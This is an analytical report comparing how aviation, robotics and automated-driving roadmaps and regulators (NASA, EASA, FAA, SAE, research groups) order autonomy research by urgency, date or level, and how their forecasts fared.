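Combining the criteria can reasonably be defended because difficulty creates urgency. If aviation needs a result by year N and the research takes D years, work must start by N − D. A certification method that is needed by 2030 and takes 15 years must be started by 2015, while a cockpit display that is needed by 2020 and takes three years can wait until 2017. The committee may have had something like this in mind, since it cited the time that projects would take as one of its reasons. However, a funder needs a date and a duration for each project to apply the formula, and the committee supplied neither.

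The projects are also too large for a single label. The work on operating without oversight includes geofencing, which keeps an aircraft inside a fixed block of airspace. The committee expected that engineers might have to certify a geofence even where the rest of the aircraft was uncertified. This is a much smaller job than building an aircraft that can diagnose its own damage and recover, but both tasks are in the same "most difficult" project. Sorting the tasks individually would have taken more work but given funders much more information.

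### NASA's three periods

NASA divides its aeronautics research into "strategic thrusts", the sixth of which concerned autonomy. *ARMD Strategic Thrust 6* (Ballin, August 2016) presents a draft roadmap for this thrust with three periods, each with its own kind of autonomy.

| Period | What the systems can do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2025 | Achieve goals for single functions, with "bounded" autonomy | Supervise most of the time |
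| 2025 to 2035 | Achieve goals for whole missions, with authority that grows as they earn trust | Work in teams with machines, sharing control according to the situation |
| After 2035 | Carry out policies, through many systems that cooperate | Mainly set strategic goals |

A function-level goal for an aircraft might be to keep clear of other traffic, and a mission-level goal might be to inspect a pipeline. A policy-level goal for a network might be to keep delays low across a region.

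The draft drew on seven earlier documents, including the committee's report, and contained 30 research challenges. NASA staff linked each of the committee's tasks to these challenges, but the committee's reason for grouping the projects was largely lost. Ballin introduces them as eight high-priority projects, without saying which four were the most urgent and difficult, and sorts NASA's own work by date and degree of autonomy. He also marks three projects for particular NASA attention: modelling and simulation, nontraditional technologies, and safety and efficiency. Two of the three come from the committee's lower group. The committee had itself named them as areas of particular interest to NASA, so the agency's strengths seem to have counted for more than urgency.

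NASA found another way to separate work that could bring early benefits from work that could not. Ballin describes two paths to run in parallel. On the "evolutionary" path, engineers add autonomy to existing aircraft and air traffic systems, under existing rules, to improve missions that people can already carry out. On the "revolutionary" path, they start from scratch and attempt missions that would be impossible without autonomy. This comes close to filling in the combinations that the committee left out, because easy, useful work can proceed at the same time as hard work.

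NASA collected 46 comments on the draft, mostly positive or neutral. Ballin reports that one person doubted the third period altogether, because the rest of the industry did not appear to be heading for distributed, collaborating systems. Another complained that the scope had become so broad that it could support "nearly any form of autonomy research". A roadmap that broad gives a research manager little help in deciding what to turn down.

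### The 2025 list and what existed by then

Ballin's draft lists dozens of capabilities for 2025, including unmanned aircraft that avoid collisions without human help, traffic services for low-altitude drones, aircraft that land themselves when the pilot is incapacitated, and experimental tugs that tow airliners to the runway. He predicted that each could at least be demonstrated in a relevant environment, though he did not expect all of them to be in widespread use. Such a demonstration is easy to achieve for any capability with a determined sponsor.

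Some capabilities on the 2025 list arrived early. In 2020 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, certified Garmin's Autoland, which takes over a light aircraft when the pilot cannot fly, chooses an airport and lands. In July 2024 the FAA allowed several companies to fly delivery drones beyond their operators' sight in the same airspace near Dallas, using shared software services to keep the drones apart. This permission applied only to particular operators, and the FAA did not propose general rules for such flights until August 2025. NASA's *Strategic Implementation Plan 2023* (2023) reports that the agency had delivered tools for managing aircraft trajectories to the FAA, which is part of what the list describes for air traffic.

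Autoland follows fixed procedures. The FAA approved it four years before publishing any plan for software that learns, so it reached the market without an answer to the question the 2014 committee considered most urgent. Much of the list may also reach the market without that answer. Ballin left "extensive machine-based learning" to 2025 to 2035, and an aircraft can do a great deal with rules that engineers wrote in advance.

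Certification moved more slowly than aircraft development. One of NASA's 17 candidate products for 2025 was a first set of certification standards for autonomous systems, which regulators and industry were supposed to agree on. The standards were to include methods for certifying systems continuously during use. In November 2025 the European regulator published its first proposed rules for software that learns, and it had not finished them by September 2026. The 2025 list did better on demonstrations than on standards, as one would expect, since a demonstration needs one team and a test range, while a standard needs competitors and regulators to agree on what counts as proof.

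### A longer plan for verification

NASA's next attempt at a plan covered only verification and validation and looked ahead to 2045. The project's web page, Boeing and NASA's *2022 Autonomy Verification & Validation Workshop* (2022), lists a team from Boeing, Collins Aerospace, GE and three universities, with five advisers from the FAA. Ufuk Topcu, whose 2020 report on assured autonomy gave a list without stages, led the group at the University of Texas.

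The team expected new air services to begin with people in control, then become more autonomous because they would otherwise cost too much to run. As people moved from controlling aircraft to monitoring them, checks made before release would merge with checks made in flight. The team set out to list the verification needs at each step, the technologies that could meet them, and the air services each technology would make possible. It also asked where DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, falls short, and how to account for people's unnoticed contributions to safety. The 2014 committee had raised much the same question about people.

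Linking each need to a service is a firmer basis for judging urgency than a committee's perception. If a missing test method is all that prevents a cargo service from starting, the method's urgency depends on how soon somebody wants the service. The UT Austin Center for Autonomy's *Autonomy Verification & Validation Roadmap and Vision 2045* describes the finished report as concentrating on new kinds of air transport, with learning algorithms and the mixing of machines and people as particular difficulties. However, forecasts of demand for air taxis can also be wrong, which would make the research priorities based on them wrong.

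### Europe approves the simplest uses first

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) organises its work by how much the machine does. In a paper for a September 2026 regulators' conference, EASA (2026) defines four levels. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no direct link to a decision. At Level 1, it assists a person, who decides. At Level 2, it takes decisions or acts automatically while a person oversees it. At Level 3, it may operate with little or no real-time human intervention. Daedalean's camera-based landing aid belongs to the lower part of Level 1, according to AIN (2024).

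EASA wrote its guidance in the same order. Its first concept paper covered Level 1, which EASA said would be the baseline for the higher levels. A second, in March 2024, refined this guidance and added Level 2. On 3 June 2026, EASA published a draft that extends the series to Level 3, where EASA (2026) expects operations with a remote or absent human user. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. The comment period closed on 12 August.

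EASA's rules lag well behind its guidance. AIN's *EASA Updates Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2023) described a plan to write general requirements first and then adapt them to each branch of aviation. EASA published the general part on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which responds to the European Union's AI Act and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026. As of 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not yet replied to the comments or published the second proposal, which will cover the separate branches. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* had given 2026 as the date for that proposal.

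EASA began with applications that companies wanted soon and that seemed comparatively easy to approve. This combination is hard to see in the 2014 committee's two groups. EASA's order is roughly the reverse of the committee's, but the two don't conflict, because researchers should start early on the problems that take longest, while a regulator should start with the applications it can already assess.

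The levels are an imperfect guide to difficulty. In general, the less a person can do to catch an error, the more the manufacturer has to prove about the software. But if a landing aid misplaces the runway a few seconds before touchdown, a pilot who is formally in charge may have no time to notice. EASA acknowledges that simply putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It wants the evidence to match both the risk and how much people rely on the system. A tool whose output someone fully and independently checks might need no approval of its own. Two Level 1 systems could therefore need very different amounts of proof.

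### The FAA separates learned systems from learning ones

The main distinction in the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in August 2024, is between "learned" AI, which learns offline, and "learning" AI, which learns online. The FAA avoids the usual terms because "online" might suggest an internet connection.

A manufacturer can produce the safety evidence for a learned system before release, as it does for other equipment. It may use data recorded in service to train a better version, but it must assure each new version before installing it. The FAA expects existing regulations to be adequate, because they require equipment to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazards and do not prescribe how engineers build it. Existing methods, however, normally require engineers to trace each detail of a design back to a requirement for the whole aircraft,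 which they cannot do with the thousands of learned numbers in a neural network. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing as part of the solution and settles the details project by project.

A learning system may change between flights, so nobody can approve each version. The manufacturer would have to assure the learning process itself, and the FAA regards how to do this as a research topic. The agency says constant monitoring and repeated certification may be required. It expects this research to remain in a discovery phase for more than three years, until late 2027 at the earliest, according to *Static vs. Dynamic* in the newsletter flyingforaliving.

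The distinction between frozen and adaptive systems divides the 2014 committee's most urgent project in two. A frozen neural network can now be treated as an ordinary, if awkward, certification problem, while systems that adapt in flight remain in the laboratory. The distinction is also independent of EASA's levels. A program that only suggests radio frequencies to a pilot would be at Level 1 even if it kept learning from every flight, and a frozen program could in principle fly an aircraft alone at Level 3.

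Within the learned group, the FAA proposes to start with functions whose failure would be minor and move on to more critical ones as it gains experience. Engineers already assign each function one of five assurance levels, from A, for failures that could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. The level depends on the aircraft as well as the function. On a small drone, the FAA thinks level D may be enough even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control, which would call for the strictest level on an airliner. A manufacturer can therefore make the same technical problem easier by choosing a smaller aircraft for its first product.

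The two regulators also disagree about how to describe AI. EASA writes of cooperation and teaming between people and AI. The FAA insists on treating AI as a tool that can perform the functions of an autopilot but can never be a copilot, because describing machines as colleagues obscures who is responsible when something fails. The FAA holds the designer responsible unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. I think the FAA has the better argument at Level 2, where a company could easily blame the pilot for failing to work well with its product.

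### What followed from the agendas

NASA's roadmap draws most directly on the 2014 agenda, but it is weak evidence that the agenda changed what NASA did. According to NASA's 2023 plan, the six thrusts date from ten years earlier, before the committee had reported, so the agency had already decided to work on autonomy when the committee told it what the work should be. The links between the committee's tasks and NASA's challenges show that staff had read the report and taken it seriously, but not that NASA started or dropped a project because of it. With 30 challenges, almost any project would have matched at least one.

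The National Academies, the Council's parent body, had recommended that government, industry and universities carry out a national research agenda. Two years later, Ballin offered NASA's roadmap as a rough draft from which the aviation community might develop one. That suggests the national agenda had not been widely adopted.

Some successes fit the 2014 agenda but did not result from it. The committee wanted systems that detect and avoid other aircraft without constant supervision. The FAA's example of AI already in aviation is ACAS X, a collision avoidance system. It uses risk models developed through machine learning, whereas its predecessor used rules written for particular scenarios. Work on ACAS X began several years before the committee reported.

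Vision 2045 was meant to support NASA's long-range planning and so influence its funding, but a change in the budget would be better evidence of that influence than a stated purpose. The project's connection with the FAA is better documented and goes beyond the five advisers on the team. *Roadmap to AI/ML at the FAA* (Pham, 2023) records that an advisory subcommittee on aircraft safety welcomed the FAA's work with NASA on the project and asked the FAA for a phased roadmap of its own.

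The FAA's response to its advisers is much easier to trace. After they recommended work on AI assurance in 2022, the agency hired a chief adviser on AI that June, began planning its roadmap in January 2023, held two rounds of discussion with industry, and published the roadmap in August 2024 (FAA, 2024). The 2014 committee had also found that the FAA would need to develop expertise in autonomy and issue new guidance. The FAA has since hired AI specialists, but the 2024 roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, and in it the agency acknowledges that existing guidance is inadequate for learned systems.

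EASA's guidance has had the clearest effect on products. Regulators can attach special conditions to a design that existing rules do not cover, and EASA reports that certification projects already use its first two concept papers in this way. An applicant with a Level 1 system has had to meet requirements based on the agency's staged plan, years before the formal rules are ready.

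## Sorting problems by expected date in robotics

Two groups of researchers who study how to verify robots have sorted their work by time, as NASA did in its draft roadmap. Farrell and colleagues assign their targets to spans of 0 to 10, 10 to 20 and more than 20 years. Leahy and colleagues say which results will probably be usable first, but decline to give dates. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Brian Logan took part in both efforts.

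### A blank roadmap and three questions

The version that sorts problems by expected date began at a workshop with 30 participants at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands from 10 to 14 June 2024. The organisers wanted to bring together researchers who use formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving what software will do, and researchers who build software agents that reason about goals. The first group often lacks realistic examples to try its methods on, and the second often doesn't know what those methods can offer. Eleven case studies, including a spacecraft that grasps debris and a robot that helps hospital staff assess emergency patients, gave the two groups common examples to discuss.

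The participants then split into three groups, and each filled in a blank roadmap by answering three questions: what the future should look like, how to get there, and what the important milestones are. Farrell and colleagues merged the answers into one chart.

On the first question, participants stressed cooperation between disciplines and better ways to verify that a machine's cameras recognise what is in front of them. Their answers to the second included laws that settle liability for accidents, small pilot schemes to win public acceptance, and technical tools such as software that links different kinds of evidence.

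The earliest milestone is to combine two existing designs, MAPE-K and BDI. In MAPE-K, a control loop monitors a system, analyses what it finds, plans a change and carries it out, using a shared store of knowledge. In BDI, a program chooses its plans according to explicit beliefs and goals, which makes its choices easier to explain. Researchers have already demonstrated one combination in an underwater pipeline inspection task. Later milestones include mathematical proofs about neuro-symbolic systems, which join neural networks to explicit rules, and machines that keep checking their own behaviour.

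None of the three questions asks for a date. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that the merged roadmap needed more clearly defined deliverables, and they suggest some in a table:

| 0 to 10 years | 10 to 20 years | More than 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Curated benchmark case studies | Languages for specifying component contracts | Systems that monitor and verify themselves |
| Standardised terminology | Monitor synthesis | Broad regulatory acceptance |
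| Standardised scoring rubrics | Reusable assurance case patterns | Certified neuro-symbolic autonomy |
| Evidence templates | Tool interoperability | |

The rubrics would let researchers compare verification methods on the same scale. A component contract states what one part of a system guarantees and under what assumptions. For example, a camera unit might guarantee to detect anyone within 20 metres in daylight. Monitor synthesis automatically turns a written requirement into a program that checks for violations while the system runs. An assurance case pattern is the outline of a safety argument that engineers can reuse for another machine.

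Farrell and colleagues offer the table as an incomplete starting point, and they don't explain how they chose the spans. They also don't say whether the years are counted from the workshop in 2024 or the report in 2026, so the first span could end in 2034 or 2036.

### Scheduling deliverables instead of problems

The same report also lists problems without dates. One is the "reality gap" between models and physical machines. In the debris case study, some requirements seemed satisfactory in simulation until engineers tried the real hardware. A benchmark could measure this gap, but nothing in the table would close it. The table also has no separate entry for verifying cameras and other vision systems, which the report singles out for attention in the coming years, so a funder who read only the table would miss this problem.

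A deliverable can also arrive while the problem behind it remains unsolved. A committee could publish an evidence template next year and leave a blank under "evidence that the camera recognises pedestrians". People are willing to set dates for deliverables partly because a group can schedule the writing of a document even when it can't schedule the discovery needed to solve the problem.

Work on some entries has started well ahead of their dates. In September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies met researchers in Manchester to discuss inspection robots for railways, nuclear sites, underwater structures and fires. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports that the host research centre planned to develop reusable assurance patterns, which Farrell and colleagues' later table places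 10 to 20 years away. The plan and the table could both be right if the centre soon produces a pattern for one kind of robot and other industries take until the 2040s to adopt it. But Farrell and colleagues don't say whether a date marks the first usable version or general use, which could differ by ten years or more for a manufacturer.

Regulatory acceptance is the only item in the table that researchers can't deliver. It depends on legislation, staff and officials' willingness to accept unfamiliar evidence, and the workshop participants expected it to take a long time. If it is late, readers can't tell from the table whether the research failed or the institutions were slow.

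Acceptance also tends to come one industry at a time, as it did with the United Nations rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026. These rules fall far short of "broad" acceptance, but they show that a single date for acceptance fits poorly. The regulators in Manchester were more immediately concerned about the shortage of established standards and benchmarks for autonomous robots. Benchmarks are in the table's first column, and progress on them could make what is in the last column happen sooner.

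### Recommendations in order, without dates

Leahy and colleagues are a working group within the IEEE, an international engineering association, with members from industry, universities and government. Their recommendations cover five areas, beginning with requirements. They want standard methods for turning legal, ethical and social expectations into precise specifications. They warn that some of these properties may be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could always determine whether a system has them.

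Another set of recommendations concerns the links between parts of a system. A rule about stopping for pedestrians involves the signals from a camera, a decision to brake, and the movement of the brakes. Engineers describe each in different terms and may be able to verify each separately, but combining the results into a claim about the whole car is much harder.

Leahy and colleagues also ask what a machine should do when it can no longer behave as intended. A monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but the car also needs a way to choose whether to brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop. Researchers need ways to specify and verify such fallback behaviour. They also need to distinguish a machine operating outside the conditions it was designed for from one whose internal model of those conditions is wrong. The most ambitious proposal in this area is a machine that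 updates its own verification, perhaps by running new simulations after it has learned something, but someone would still have to verify the part of the machine that does this.

The fourth area is techniques for software that autonomous systems depend on, such as planners and fault-diagnosis programs. Engineers can measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, but they have no equivalent measure for a planner's model of the world. The last recommendation is to present the same safety argument in different forms, because users, insurers and developers need different amounts of detail.

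The group charted its recommendations, with those likely to be usable soonest at the top. It gave no timescale because it expected the time required to vary widely between applications and industries. This is a good reason to avoid a single date, but it also casts some doubt on a single order, since industries may solve the problems in different orders. A robot vacuum cleaner can easily fall back on stopping where it is. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but its designers can draw on decades of written requirements that makers of household robots lack. Fallback behaviour might therefore come before good requirements for household robots and after them for aircraft.

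### What a date adds to an order

Expected dates help funders plan. A ministry could build a ten-year programme from the first column of Farrell and colleagues' table, and an auditor could check in 2036 what it had produced. If the table gave only the order, the ministry would know what to expect first but not whether to budget for three years or thirty. The dated spans are still too wide to show which of the four near-term deliverables should get the next three-year grant.

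When the pace of research changes, the expected order of results is more reliable than their placement in time spans. Suppose a group expects three results after 8, 16 and 24 years, and puts one in each of the three spans. If research goes twice as fast as expected, the results arrive after 4, 8 and 12 years. Two of the three placements are now wrong, but the order is still correct. The order can become wrong too if some work speeds up more than the rest. For example, if software for writing proofs improved quickly while regulators worked at their usual pace, some technical results could arrive before institutional changes that the group had expected first.

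Dates are easier to check, but how easily depends on the span. A problem placed at 0 to 10 years can only have been placed too early, and this cannot be confirmed until the ten years are over. A problem placed at more than 20 years can only have been placed too late. If certified neuro-symbolic autonomy were achieved in 2035, its placement there would be wrong, but if it is never achieved, the placement can never be refuted. Placements in the middle span are the most open to refutation, because a result can come either before or after it.

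An order is even harder to refute. If Leahy and colleagues list one method above another and neither becomes usable, the order can't be shown to be wrong, no matter how many decades pass.

Neither kind of list is a schedule for starting work, because, as in aviation, the research that takes longest may have to start first.

### Goals at five, ten and fifteen years

*A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013) set goals for 5, 10 and 15 years in each area it covered, from factories to space, and identified the technologies that each goal would require. It updated a document first published in 2009 and drew on five workshops with more than 160 people.

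Their goals for autonomous driving are precise enough to check:

| Due | Where vehicles would drive | How safely |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Any modern town or city with clearly lit and marked roads | Comparably to a human driver |
| 2023 | Any city, unpaved roads, and some off-road terrain | As safely as the average human-driven car |
| 2028 | Anywhere that people can drive | More safely than a driver with less than a year's experience |

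The safety standard does not rise as the driving environments get harder. The explicit safety test for 2028 is weaker than the one for 2023 because it compares vehicles with a new driver, who is usually less safe than the average driver. The last goal, which the roadmap's contributors expected to be met within 15 years, also requires vehicles to learn on their own how to handle situations they have never encountered, such as extreme weather. Learning this on the road would be online learning, which the SASWG later put among the problems that may have no solution.

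The next edition appeared in November 2016. The researchers said that self-driving cars had far outpaced the predictions made in 2013, according to UC San Diego, where the lead author worked. The contributors nevertheless postponed two goals by three years. The new ten-year goal, as quoted in Xconomy's *New U.S. “Roadmap” Lays Out Routes to Accelerate Robotic Technologies*, repeats the old one almost word for word, which moved its due date from 2023 to 2026. Fortune (2016) quotes a fifteen-year goal that also matches the old wording, so that date moved from 2028 to 2031.

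The field did not stay ahead of schedule for long. In June 2026, eight years after the first goal fell due, Farrell and colleagues saw public acceptance of driverless cars beginning in certain cities, but described these services as relatively controlled experiments in which accidents still happen. This was well short of the goal, which required a standard of safety in any modern town or city. A company could run a safe service in a few carefully mapped cities and still not meet it.

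The safety part would take a long time to confirm in any case. Henrik Christensen, who led the roadmap, noted in 2016 that human drivers cover about 100 million miles between fatal accidents. By the same arithmetic as for accident-free hours, ruling out a worse rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 million miles without a fatal accident. A thousand cars each driving 200 miles a day would need just over four years to cover that distance. Even if the cars had been ready in 2023, their makers could not have demonstrated their safety by this measure until 2027. Anyone who sets a dated safety goal should therefore specify whether the system must be safe by that date or must also have been shown to be safe.

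The 2013 goals for robots that work beside people have done better. The five-year goal was the widespread use of "soft-axis guarding", in which safety-rated software limits a robot's movements and can partly replace a physical fence. The Computing Community Consortium's *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2020) states that factories no longer need physical barriers between robots and people. This is a sweeping claim from an organisation that promotes robotics research, and what factories need may differ from what most of them use. But the goal seems at least roughly on time. It was limited to one technique in a place that the owner controls, whereas the driving goal required cars to cope with whatever they met in any town.

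The 2013 contributors also proposed judging robots in factories a success if the number of lost working days does not rise after the robots arrive. They argued that no robot can be completely safe, and that people accept cars because they have learned to live with a known risk. The measure could be checked every year, without waiting for a deadline.

The dated goals became less prominent in later editions. In the 2020 edition, only two research topics, learning systems and groups of robots, had separate headings for progress at 5, 10 and 15 years. The Computing Community Consortium's *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2024) has no such headings, and its research chapter is arranged by subject, such as perception and planning.

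### Sorting by who should act

In their 2020 report on assured autonomy, Topcu and colleagues grouped their recommendations by who should carry them out, and gave neither dates nor an order of difficulty. They recommended, for instance, that researchers treat the problems as interdependent, that educators pay more attention to what employers need, and that funders coordinate the creation of a network of institutes.

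The recommendations put one set of steps in order. Two of the bodies behind the workshops were to set up a working group, the group would design the network of institutes, and the network would then carry out the research. Each step depends on the one before it, so the order would be the same at any pace. This order applies only to the organisations, not to the technical problems.

Topcu and colleagues had reason to be wary of ranking the problems themselves, because they argued that postponing work on safety, security or privacy could undermine progress on the other two. A car with a well-tested driving program is still dangerous if an attacker can change what its sensors report. This is a fair objection to finishing one subject before starting the next, but a funder with a limited budget still has to choose among projects within each subject. The report suggests a catalogue of existing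 capabilities to help with this choice, and new benchmarks to measure progress. Farrell and colleagues were still asking for benchmarks six years later.

### Effects on programmes and funding

The "Assured Autonomy" report has had some influence on vocabulary. Abeywickrama and colleagues used its definition of assured autonomy in their account of the Manchester workshop with regulators. No funding programme or standard can yet be traced to Leahy and colleagues' ordering, or to Farrell and colleagues' table, which is only a few months old. The documented results of the 2024 workshop are academic, including plans for a themed collection of papers in a Royal Society journal.

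The American roadmaps have a much stronger claim to have influenced government funding. Their organisers presented the first edition to members of Congress interested in robotics on 21 May 2009, and the government launched the National Robotics Initiative, a multi-agency research programme, in 2011. *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013) said that the first edition had led to the Initiative. Robohub's *Capitol Hill event welcomes revised robotics roadmap* (2013) also credited the first edition with inspiring the programme, and valued the programme at $50 million. The Computing Community Consortium, which supported the roadmaps, later put the annual budget at more than $100 million.

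Most of this testimony comes from people who produced or sponsored the roadmaps. The report *Next Generation Robotics* lists robots' potential to improve economic productivity and ordinary citizens' quality of life among the Initiative's main drivers. The 2009 roadmap probably helped persuade the government to fund robotics, but none of these accounts shows that its dated goals determined which projects received the money.

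*Next Generation Robotics and Automation*, a document from the US standards agency NIST, makes the case for work on robotics by quoting the first roadmap's prediction that the technology would build new companies and create jobs in the near term. This economic argument does not depend on the roadmap's dated research goals.

Despite the later editions, the government had discontinued the Initiative by 2024, and the congressional group had been inactive since May 2019. In its 2024 roadmap, the Consortium asks for the group to be revived and for a new programme like the Initiative, citing a shortage of workers and the United States' fall from fourth to tenth in the world in its use of robots. It does not list missed research goals among the reasons the programme ended.

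## Sorting problems by degree of autonomy in automated driving

Carmakers usually describe their progress towards driverless cars by how much of the driving the machine does. They use a scale from 0 to 5 that SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued in January 2014. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides the work as follows:

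| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when something fails | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Person and system | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when asked | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
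| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature controls both while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the person may stop watching the road but must take over on request. Even a Level 5 car could stop for a flood or a white-out, as a sensible human driver would.

### How a classification became a ladder

SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a two-page summary of the 2014 standard, states that the levels imply no particular order of market introduction, but it also offers distinctions "for a step-wise progression through the levels". Many readers gave the second statement more weight, partly because the levels were numbered. In 2015 the European Road Transport Research Advisory Council drew the levels as rising steps on a timeline. The European Union then funded L3Pilot, a project that tested Level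 3 functions on public roads from 2017 to 2021.

The 2021 edition of the standard explicitly rejects this reading. It calls the levels nominal, meaning that the numbers are only names, and says that they do not rank systems by merit, sophistication or order of deployment. It also forbids fractional levels such as "Level 2.5".

The levels would make poor milestones for funders in any case, because nobody can measure them. According to SAE International, the manufacturer assigns a level based on what it intends the feature to do, and no set of tests could conclusively verify the assignment. A prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still formally has the role of being ready to take over.

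The levels also do not rise in order of difficulty. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses behind barriers that keep everyone else out. A Level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, needs much more capable technology. SAE International acknowledges that, for simplicity, its scale combines the division of work between person and machine with the conditions in which the machine works (the operational design domain), although the two are independent. A full description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 has to give both the level and the operational design domain.

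Alexander and colleagues thought it was too early to look for solutions that cover "all systems of autonomy level X", and wanted to solve special cases first.

### Handing control back to a driver

The SASWG put driver readiness in its second horizon. The driver must be ready and able to take control, and must understand that the car has handed it over. Alexander and colleagues consider this much harder in an emergency. They cite a German government ethics commission, which wanted cars designed so that the need for an abrupt handover is "virtually obviated".

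UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 as the first international rules for a Level 3 system, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop itself. At 130 kilometres an hour, the car covers 361 metres in that time. Ten seconds may be enough for a predictable event such as the end of a motorway. If a load falls off a lorry 100 metres ahead, the car reaches it in less than three seconds, so the system has to respond without the driver.

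A Level 3 developer has to build much of what a Level 4 car needs. Under SAE International's definitions, a feature that can stop the car safely in most foreseeable conditions, but not all, is still Level 3, and the driver handles the exceptions. These become harder to handle as the system improves, because the driver stops expecting them. If a car needed the driver to take over once every 5,000 miles, a commuter who used the feature for 20 miles a day would have to do so once in 250 days of driving.

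Around 2013, Google lent employees prototype cars that drove themselves on freeways, and cameras inside recorded people napping and using their phones. The company abandoned the product and concentrated on cars that need no driver.

Alexander and colleagues list driver readiness as a problem for Levels 3 and 4, but under the SAE definitions the problem largely disappears at Level 4. A Level 4 motorway feature may prompt its passenger to take over at the exit, but if the passenger is asleep, the car stops safely. A driverless taxi in a restricted area has no driver, so it needs no handover.

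The market has developed accordingly. IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Level 2 systems are widely available, Level 3 cars are very rare, and Level 5 cars do not exist. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has offered a Level 4 service to the public since 2020. Difficulty is probably only part of the reason Level 3 cars are so rare. A manufacturer that lets drivers look away may also have to accept more legal responsibility for a feature that might work only in traffic jams.

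Remote assistants can still advise a Level 4 car when its software can't reliably interpret a scene, while the car keeps driving itself. If the car relied on a remote person to take over the driving when something failed, SAE International would class it as Level 3. Remote advice can also be wrong. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* describes a Waymo car that stopped behind a school bus in January 2026, then drove on after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present.

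### Forecasts made in levels and years

In August 2016, Ford announced a Level 4 car without a steering wheel or pedals that would carry passengers commercially in 2021. General Motors told investors in 2017 that it would launch robotaxis in dense cities in 2019. In March 2018, Waymo announced plans for up to 20,000 driverless Jaguars, enough for about a million trips a day. A year later, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

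All four were much too optimistic. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo passed 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026, or about 71,000 a day. That is about a fourteenth of what the company had in mind eight years earlier.

Several companies gave up in the meantime. Uber announced in December 2020 that it would transfer its self-driving division to Aurora, a start-up, and Lyft sold its self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021. Argo AI closed in October 2022 after its backers, Ford and Volkswagen, withdrew, and Ford moved its spending to Level 2 and Level 3 systems. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

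A forecast of "Level 4 by 2021" came true if taken literally, because Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, but the service covered only part of the metropolitan area. The forecasts were wrong about how widely the cars would operate, which the level number does not measure.

By late 2026, driverless services had become an ordinary business in some places. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless Waymo rides in California in September. Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Mynet's *Robot Taksiler Nerelerde Yaygın?* (2026) lists services by Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide in Chinese cities, and commercial rides in Abu Dhabi and Dubai.

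### Widening the conditions instead of raising the level

A developer can also keep the level fixed and widen the operational design domain in stages. Waymo has stayed at Level 4 while adding San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Its public service covered 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and that October it expanded across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

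Companies limit the domain by more than place. Some leave out freeways or complicated left turns at first. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Tesla moved its closing time in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m., and that Musk said the main obstacle to running later was the risk of hitting pets that are hard to see in the dark. Unlike the goal of reaching Level 5, a step like this gives engineers a definite problem to solve.

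It also gives a regulator something specific to withdraw. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had entered active construction zones. Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reports that Waymo then paused freeway service nationwide and filed two recalls to improve how its cars handle closed lanes and intersections where people direct traffic. Early plans for automated driving often began with freeways, which have no pedestrians or crossings. These incidents suggest that a regular environment can still produce rare, high-speed situations that a machine handles badly.

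The size of the service area is a poor measure of progress. A service that covers three types of road, in dry weather and rain, by day and by night, handles 12 combinations of conditions. Expanding to another city with the same roads and weather adds none, although it may bring unfamiliar signs and driving habits, while covering snow in the original city adds six. Waymo and Tesla have concentrated on the warm southern states, and Waymo's northernmost service is in Denver. In May 2026, Waymo recalled vehicles after floodwater washed one of them off a road in San Antonio, and by October it considered the problem fixed.

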